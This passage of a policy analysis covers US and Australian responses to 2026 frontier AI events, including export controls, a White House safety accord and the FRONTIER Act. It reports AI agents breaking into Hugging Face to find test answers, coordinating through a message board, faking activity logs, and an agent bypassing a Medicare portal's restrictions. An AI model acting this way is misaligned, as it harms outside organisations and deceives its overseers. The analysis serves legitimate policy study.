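Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It reported that the classifier blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused more harmless programming requests. These measures had little to do with nationality, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed to meet the Commerce Department's concern about foreign users. The most likely explanation is that officials were worried about misuse by anyone and used export controls because those were available. This resembles Kingdon's account of ready-made solutions, except that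 the solution here was a legal power instead of a draft policy.

### Deciding case by case

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic was negotiating. In late June, OpenAI limited the model to a small group of approved customers at the government's request and delayed the full public launch. The Straits Times attributes the closer oversight in general to a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern might misuse advanced models.

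| Date in 2026 | Action | Legal basis | Position of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | early access for government testers | president's authority over agencies | free to decline |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 closed to foreign nationals | export controls | bound to comply |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 returned to some US organisations | approval under those controls | dependent on official consent |
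| late June | GPT-5.6 limited to approved customers | request, with no published order | free to refuse in law |
| 30 June | controls withdrawn | Commerce Department's letter | no licence needed, but commitments made |

OpenAI was probably less free to refuse than it seems. It had just seen a competitor lose its two best models on a Friday evening, which would make any company think carefully before saying no.

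There is a good case for deciding this way. The government acted three days after Fable's release and settled the matter eighteen days later, whereas a formal rule might have taken months. Officials could restore Mythos 5 to some users while they examined Fable 5, which a simple ban would not have allowed. And nobody could have written a sensible general standard in 2025 for models whose abilities surprised people in 2026.

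Companies could not know what would get a model stopped. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to stop a model, no frontier developer could release one, because it doubted that anyone could yet build a model that resisted every such attempt. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale even though Anthropic's evidence indicated that it could do the same things. Customers had no warning either, and the order also affected American users who were not its target. Axios described the result as an "ad hoc regulatory environment".

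OpenAI's Sam Altman thought extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but disliked "the government picking the customers". A firm with early access to a model like GPT-5.6 can repair its software and improve its products before its rivals. Officials who choose those firms therefore give them a commercial advantage, and might favour the president's friends or companies they already know. The order of 2 June had already provided for officials and developers to choose early users together, but only for models that developers volunteered. There is a reasonable security argument for involving officials in the choice, because power companies and banks need time to fix their systems before criminals get the same tools. Their involvement would be easier to accept if the government published its criteria.

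Anthropic said that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It was asking for a power that officials could use against it, so its complaint was not only about losing sales.

The framework of 2 June could have supplied some of the missing standards. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House had sent a draft to the leading laboratories by 27 July, but that no version was public by the end of the month. The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, opened under the Treasury on 14 July. In the same month Chris Fall, who had joined the talks with Anthropic, left as head of CAISI after three months. CAISI was the office best placed to make the harder technical judgements the government was taking on, and it was now looking for a new director.

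### The calls to slow down

In late July, more than 1,100 researchers and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed a petition asking the American government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents were behind the Hugging Face intrusion.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the idea on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside the laboratories, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and promised to match that commitment, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry as a whole did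 not need to slow down.

Trump dismissed the idea. By 14 September he had said, according to Axios, that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president. Two weeks later he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The Czech report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, from iDNES.cz, says he does not share the fear that AI could escape control and destroy humanity, and that he believes nobody can halt its development.

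People close to the administration had long attributed such warnings to self-interest. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes the rules, or influences the regulator, to its own advantage. A slowdown agreed among the leading companies could do that, since it might preserve their lead. In July 2026 more than 20 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a statement making a related argument to the administration, that restricting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would concentrate power in a few developers. Anthropic did not sign it. Amodei opposed a blanket ban on such models but wanted compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

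The accusers are right about a danger in the remedy, but that does not show that the warning is false. Motives are hard to establish, and the petition's signers included employees who had less to gain from capture than their companies did. It seems more useful to consider the proposals separately. An agreement between rivals to slow down could protect them from competition, so it would need government supervision. Placing independent evaluators inside a laboratory mostly burdens that laboratory.

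The administration mainly argued that coming second was the greater danger. In the order of 2 June, Trump linked America's lead in AI to its refusal to "stifle" innovation with heavy regulation, and presented advanced AI as a source of national strength. On this view, if American companies paused and Chinese ones did not, the most capable systems would end up with a rival government that Washington could not inspect or restrain. American hospitals and power companies would also have weaker tools to defend themselves. The dangers of moving fast would remain, but the United States would have less influence over them.

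The argument is strongest against a pause by one country, but the petition asked for an international effort and Amodei proposed global cooperation. Amodei also supported limiting China's access to advanced chips, which would help the United States keep its lead while it took more care. Being first also does little to prevent a loss of control. An American agent that escapes from a test endangers Americans even if a Chinese laboratory is a year behind.

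Much depends on how large the American lead is and whether China would keep to an agreement that both sides could check, and both are uncertain. The United States would have room for several months of extra testing if its lead were two years, but not if it were two months. The new dialogue with China makes an agreement a little more plausible, though the two countries have promised only to talk, not to allow inspections.

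### The accord of 29 September

Trump got the companies to promise more checks without slowing them down. On 29 September the heads of the largest AI companies had lunch at the White House, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what the administration called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

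Under the accord, each company agreed to introduce internal controls that monitor what its models can do, to form an internal team for this work, to work with independent outside auditors, and to set up an independent committee to oversee the teams carrying out the controls. Zuckerberg said the companies wanted to give people confidence that the technology "works in the way we intended".

All four layers depend on the company to some extent, since it writes the controls, employs the team, hires the auditor and provides the committee from its own board. Financial auditing also depends on the company, but it can still work when the law punishes false accounts and auditors fear losing their licences. The accord has no such sanctions, though it calls for outside audits sooner than any state law, since those in Illinois do not start until 2028.

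The accord also does not appear to address the pace of AI development, the issue that the petitioners and Amodei had raised. Its reported commitments concern how a company checks its models, so a company could meet all of them and still release models at its usual pace.

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. However, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

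Public opinion gave the White House a reason to do something visible. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 per cent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community. A few hours after the lunch, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The newspaper interpreted this as an attempt to improve the technology's image. The order changed no company's duties, and for now the new term has the same statutory definition as the old one.

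### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Gulf News' *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI* names its four leaders: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds that Vance and Bessent, the Treasury secretary, will take part.

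Trump said the force's task was to keep America in the lead while protecting the interests of all Americans. It is also supposed to handle the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. A single body could prevent a repeat of June, when the government ordered a company to withdraw a product three days after its launch, even though the company had worked with several agencies beforehand. But none of the six people named runs the Commerce Department, which controls exports and houses CAISI.

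The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the task force will pursue foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who try to compromise American AI. This continues the June order's emphasis on misuse. By then the midterm elections had produced new Democratic majorities, which Engadget expected to investigate the companies' dealings with the administration.

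Members of the Super Intelligence Force met the six signatories of the accord on 3 December and announced the first deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December. Each also agreed to announce by then how it planned to introduce controls, including some to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". That wording brings the risk of losing control of AI into an agreement with the White House, whereas the June order had concentrated on cyber capabilities and criminals. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

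The published deadlines do not require companies to release their auditors' findings, so the public may learn only that an audit took place. The force has 120 days to produce its own report. If the 120 days run from Trump's announcement, they end on 1 February 2027, the day after the companies' last deadline, so the force's members will have to write most of the report before they know whether the companies have kept their promises.

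## The 2026 intrusions by AI agents: how governments learned of them

AI agents had already got into computer systems unexpectedly many times when the companies promised the Super Intelligence Force that they would stop models doing so. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI alone had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. No government detected the two best-known cases itself. Officials had to rely on the victim, which could see a break-in but not always who was behind it, or on the developer, which could find out what its agents had done if it looked.

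### Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the exercises. They ran code on its servers, took credentials and obtained a limited amount of private data.

Hugging Face noticed the attack that week and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) blamed an autonomous AI system but named no developer. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported that the company did not know which model was responsible, or whether the attackers had used a hosted service or a model that anyone could download. An official who read the announcement would not have known whom to question.

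OpenAI did not recognise its own agents at first. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert on its own network led it to investigate, and on 20 July the two companies realised they had been tracing the same stolen credentials. OpenAI (2026) admitted responsibility the next day. In its post, OpenAI described working with Hugging Face, a software supplier and its own safety committees, but did not mention notifying any government. European officials later said OpenAI had told the Commission privately before the news came out.

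OpenAI described earlier warnings in its technical report of 26 August. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alarm on 5 July, OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed the tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs. As far as is publicly known, none of these warnings reached a government before the attack.

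METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. About 1,200 agents had found an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had limited what the investigators could examine. They studied the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), or from 26 June to 13 July, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Both periods leave out the warnings in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had handled the incident. Their analysis is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved, but not of what OpenAI's managers knew and when, which a regulator would probably most want to establish.

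### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed its agents' past activity and found that one had broken into an Australian government website on 18 June. The agent's assignment was to research medical spending. When it failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and bypassed the restrictions there. It retrieved some non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

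Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of official emails and messages to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an address that members of the public use to report security flaws. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not see the email until the next afternoon. On 15 September its staff confirmed the flaw, told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity, and took the portal offline.

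The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach only on 19 September. That day a member of the responsible minister's staff suggested getting some advice to the institute early the following week, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

The government was also slow to tell the public. On 18 September the agency's head of information security said he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything unless both sides agreed. In a briefing, officials rated the incident as low impact and said it had no regulatory implications. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September, along with a taskforce and a forensic investigation (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

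At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised. He said staff had wanted to understand more of the facts first and had seen the breach as a technical matter to raise with technical contacts. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. By then the company was monitoring its training runs in real time, and it had told the New South Wales government about a later hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

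### Dates and delays

Other developers had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that these incidents dated back to April. Mission Local reports that Meta's systems also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. A Ukrainian report from bzh.life, *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, says Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems during a security test in May, but it is a fairly weak source. Because Anthropic's and Google's cases happened during tests, they resemble the Hugging Face case more than the Medicare one, in which the agent was not supposed to be hacking anything.

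| | Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Medicare (OpenAI) | Three organisations (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | from April |
| Developer's discovery | 20 July | by 12 August | by 30 July |
| Notice to a government | European Commission, before OpenAI's announcement | Australia, 10 September | European Commission, before Anthropic's announcement |
| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 24 September, by the prime minister | 30 July |
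| Official action | California hearing on 10 August, then US and EU inquiries | taskforce, parliamentary hearing on 6 October | US and EU inquiries |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the Medicare breach and another 29 to tell the government, a total of up to 83 days. The public learned of it 14 days later. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI identified its agents' role nine days after the break-in began and admitted it on the tenth day. OpenAI's own alert helped, but so did the fact that Hugging Face had noticed the intruder and kept records that OpenAI could compare with its own, whereas Services Australia had not noticed the Medicare breach. All these intervals are based on Australian dates.

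A government can also learn of an intrusion from the press. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents had hijacked a German website.

### What the reporting laws covered

No law in force clearly required OpenAI to tell a government about either incident. At the California hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law covers a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured, so it presumably did not cover the Medicare breach. Mission Local found that it did not cover the Anthropic and Meta incidents either.

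Snow gave his view 16 days before METR and Redwood published their finding that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That finding might have brought the attack under SB 53's clause on models that deceive their developers. The clause has an exception for tests, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception, so California could perhaps have argued that the exception did not apply. The state would have had more difficulty showing that the deception had materially raised the risk of catastrophe. In a later statement to Mission Local, the office still said that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

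A broader definition would have helped Australia only a little. Counted from OpenAI's record of the Medicare breach, the 15-day deadline would have fallen on 27 August, two weeks before its email. But the deadline runs from the developer's discovery, so it would not have shortened the first 54 days, the longest part of the delay. The report would have gone to California, and the text of the law on CounselStack lets the state pass reports to its legislature and governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments.

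The EU's requirement to report serious incidents came closer to covering the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could argue that the AI Act did not apply, because most of the activity came from a research prototype it never intended to release. That argument is weakened by the fact that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had begun supplying GPT-5.6 to approved customers in late June. Australia had no compulsory reporting scheme for AI incidents, but its government was considering one, and OpenAI said it would welcome such a scheme.

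Voluntary commitments were not an adequate substitute. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) recorded OpenAI's internal plans for responding to incidents, but found no framework at Google DeepMind for reporting serious ones. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, calls California's SB 53 a critical first step but argues that the state will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

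### The official inquiries

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Associated Press, 2026, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*). At that point it had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). The investigation also covered METR (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on their security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies.

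Consumer law may be an awkward way to deal with these attacks. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, thinks companies should be liable for harm their products cause, and objects to treating AI systems as people. If someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, he said, nobody asks what to do about the tool. That is a sensible warning against blaming the software instead of the company, but OpenAI had not told its agents to attack Hugging Face. The FTC would probably need to show that the company had been careless in a way that hurt consumers, or had misled them about its safeguards.

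California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced his own investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September, Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Members of Congress had already demanded records from OpenAI, with little success.

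None of these inquiries appears to have led to a penalty by early December. The Australian Parliament has produced the most information so far, including Kwon's testimony and the official emails, which the government released on 23 November at a senator's request. It had an advantage over the American investigators because the victim was a government agency and the emails were in the government's own files. Those files show how officials handled the warning but contain much less about why OpenAI took 29 days to send it.

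### Misconfigured tests or a wider danger

Some people see these incidents as laboratory accidents with a fairly simple remedy. Anthropic had misconfigured the tests in which its models breached other organisations. OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure how well its models could hack, and had set them some exercises that no model had solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) counts 198 such exercises out of 898, and finds that they made up 93 per cent of the exercises the agents discussed on their message board. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, said in Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

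OpenAI called the attack an "outlier scenario". It found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the Medicare breach's impact "relatively minor". On this view, governments should ask for better test environments rather than draw conclusions about AI in general.

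The Medicare intrusion seems to be the best reply. OpenAI was also evaluating that agent, but on ordinary research, and it broke into the portal after websites had refused it data. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got out through a previously unknown software flaw, so OpenAI had not simply left the internet open to them. One of these agents described the attack in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", but the attack continued. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot".

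A hundredfold reduction could also leave many attacks. Suppose agents attacked outside systems in one run in 100,000 without the usual safeguards and one in ten million with them. A billion runs with the safeguards would still produce 100 attacks. These rates are illustrative, but OpenAI's review of past activity covered billions of runs.

The evidence supports the conclusion that agents with few safeguards will sometimes break into other people's computers to achieve a goal. It does not establish that released products often do this, or that agents seek power for its own sake. Even so, governments need to hear about such tests, because Hugging Face and Services Australia had not agreed to take part in them.

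### Whether the attacks worked as a focusing event

California held a hearing on the Hugging Face attack 20 days after OpenAI's admission, and the petition on slowing AI development followed within weeks. The Medicare breach drew the attention of Australia's prime minister, although his government rated the breach's impact as low. Australians' high regard for Medicare probably mattered more than the amount of data involved.

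But some of this attention had other causes. The FTC took its first steps before OpenAI's July disclosure, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, so the attack may have sped up the investigation but did not start it. Earlier in 2026, Albanese had announced an office to coordinate AI oversight. In an August poll, taken after the Hugging Face news but before the Medicare news, 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026)). In the United States, the government had already restricted Anthropic's models in June because of what they could do to computer networks.

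The attacks are also unusual focusing events because outsiders could not see them happen. The German website incident drew little notice for months because few people knew that OpenAI's agents were involved. The attacks drew attention after they were disclosed, and the companies often chose when to disclose them. A developer that finds such an incident can therefore influence when a policy window opens, and so can a government that would prefer to wait.

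The law changed much less than attention did. None of the governments involved appears to have brought a new reporting duty into force by early December. OpenAI asked for California's SB 53 to cover serious incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. *Congress moves at tech pace* discusses a federal bill with a 72-hour reporting deadline, and the Australian government was considering AI safety legislation for 2027. Baumgartner and Jones would expect this pattern, but four and a half months is too short to distinguish institutional friction from the ordinary time it takes to write a law.

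In early September Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws, asked the companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of AI development, with outside verification, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They still wanted governments to act, but expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond.

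## The US Congress: preemption, committees and the FRONTIER Act

The state legislators who proposed that pact had little reason to wait for Congress. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey from early that year in which 65 per cent of Americans, and 53 per cent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Yet by early December Congress still had no law on frontier models. Its members disagreed over whether a federal law should preempt state laws, and that dispute held up the most developed bill.

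### One national rule or fifty

In spring 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a tax and spending bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, to remove it. Supporters then failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In March 2026 they considered adding it to a package on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

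Trump had meanwhile acted without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the lawyer Alan Butler as saying that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. But pressure can lead a state to change its law before a court rules. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act with a milder law in May 2026, while Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original.

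The White House also intervened in Utah, where a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, had proposed a frontier AI law much like California's. In a letter to the state senate's majority leader, the White House called the bill "unfixable", and it died in the senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

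Supporters of one national rule argue that companies cannot sensibly follow fifty different ones. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), gave an example in a December debate reported by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do so. Small businesses find such conflicts hardest to manage. The CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. However, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue the CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate rests mostly on an assumption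 about growth.

Opponents of preemption reply that states acted because Congress did not. Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Fiefia would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks, which cross state lines, but leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states. He objects even to a temporary freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

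The complaint about conflicting state rules is fairly persuasive for consumer products. It is weaker for frontier models, because New York had already copied much of California's law. A better argument for federal rules on frontier models is that the federal government has intelligence agencies and technical staff that most states lack. But that doesn't justify forbidding states to go further. If Congress passed a weak law and barred states from passing stronger ones, only Congress could correct the mistake.

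### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would bar states from regulating how companies develop AI models for three years, though states could still regulate how people use the models. In return, the largest developers would have binding federal duties.

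Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes the draft, which defined catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, the same figures as in California's SB 53. The model would have to cause the harm by helping to develop a weapon of mass destruction, conducting a cyberattack, or acting harmfully without meaningful human oversight. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue would publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. The maximum penalty was $1 million per violation per day, so a violation lasting a month could cost $30 million, compared with $1 million in California.

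The draft would also have given CAISI, the federal testing centre, $100 million a year instead of $15 million, according to a Q&A from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The audit and disclosure duties would have expired after three years, along with the freeze on state laws.

Two software and technology trade groups supported the draft, while trade unions and consumer groups opposed it. Brad Carson heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards and ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's state. He said in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft turned a floor for state legislation into a "federal ceiling". The leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

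More than 200 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, also asked Congress to remove the preemption clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The near-even split suggests that the dispute was as much between levels of government as between parties.

Committees were another obstacle. The draft covered research, cybersecurity, schools, jobs and frontier models, so as a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, any of which could have delayed it or demanded changes. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan therefore split it into 11 bills, each for the committee responsible for its subject. The Science Committee approved its share in July. The safety rules and the preemption clause went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which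 still needed two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Splitting the package let the easier parts advance but did not resolve the main dispute.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, called the agents' escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in a statement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. But the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is dated 2 June, more than five weeks before the attack. An existing solution was attached to a new problem, as Kingdon would expect.

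The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists loss of control among the incidents that developers must report, even if no one is hurt. The bill does not define "loss of control", but it would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack, which fell outside California's law. It also includes a preemption clause, written to address a separate complaint that state laws conflict. Early preparation helped the sponsors introduce the bill quickly but did not settle the dispute over that clause.

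Like California's law, the bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It then sets duties by the developer's size over the previous three years:

| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | no minimum | no minimum | reports on new models and on safety incidents |
| Large | over $50 million | at least $1 billion | published safety framework, annual audit |
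| Very large | over $5 billion | at least $10 billion | continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

Most of California's duties depend on annual revenue, so a well-funded laboratory with few customers could escape them, but it could count as large under this bill.

The outside body would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. If a model worth $20 billion a year had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of contributing to a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss would be $1 billion a year and the model would pass. If the assessor put the chance at one in twenty, the expected loss would be $50 billion a year and the model would fail. Comparing benefits with risk is the right approach, but the result could depend mostly on a probability that nobody can measure well. The test also adds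 together everyone's benefits and losses, so it could permit a risk to people who gain nothing from the model.

The bill also addresses the problem that Anthropic raised in June, when the government stopped its models without publishing evidence. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the developer could challenge it at a hearing and in court. No federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds in any other way. However, an official might still try the route used in June by describing the same concern as a matter of export control.

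The preemption clause is narrower than the one in the June draft. It bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The official summary says the clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. Since those laws already exist, the word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause would preempt them.

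Congress came under more pressure in the autumn but held no vote. On 13 September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* The next day, Trump called the claim that AI would take over the world a "hoax". *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reports that 107 House Democrats asked Johnson that week to cancel the coming recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a recombined package in December.

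Instead, Trahan began to rewrite the bill after the election. On 19 November she published an outline with "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

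A floor would answer Carson's objection, but industry would lose much of what it wanted from the trade. A floor may also be hard to apply. If a state law required reports sooner than the federal one but covered fewer kinds of incident, somebody would have to decide whether the state law was stricter. By early December, Trahan had not released the full text and the House had not voted on either version. Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

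### Rival bills

Other members wanted to stop dangerous systems more directly. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes many proposals, and the table compares the main ones on frontier safety.

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | make developers able to shut systems down, and let the homeland security secretary order it after certain catastrophic incidents | introduced in July |
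| SAFE AI Act | Mark Warner (D) | have the federal standards institute lead testing and verification of models | proposed in July |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (I), Greg Casar (D) | ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new agency exists | introduced in September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Josh Gottheimer (D), Mike Lawler (R) | set standards for tracking and controlling AI agents | announced in September |
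| AI Agent Accountability Act | Josh Hawley (R), Chris Murphy (D) | let victims sue over hacking by AI agents | proposed by November |
| Revised 2023 safety bill | John Thune (R), Ted Cruz (R), Amy Klobuchar (D) | make developers responsible for reducing their models' harms | in draft in September |

A kill switch would have helped little in the week after the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI did not yet know that the agents were its own. Testing before release would not have prevented the attack, because it happened during a test. Both measures would need secure test environments and good monitoring to work.

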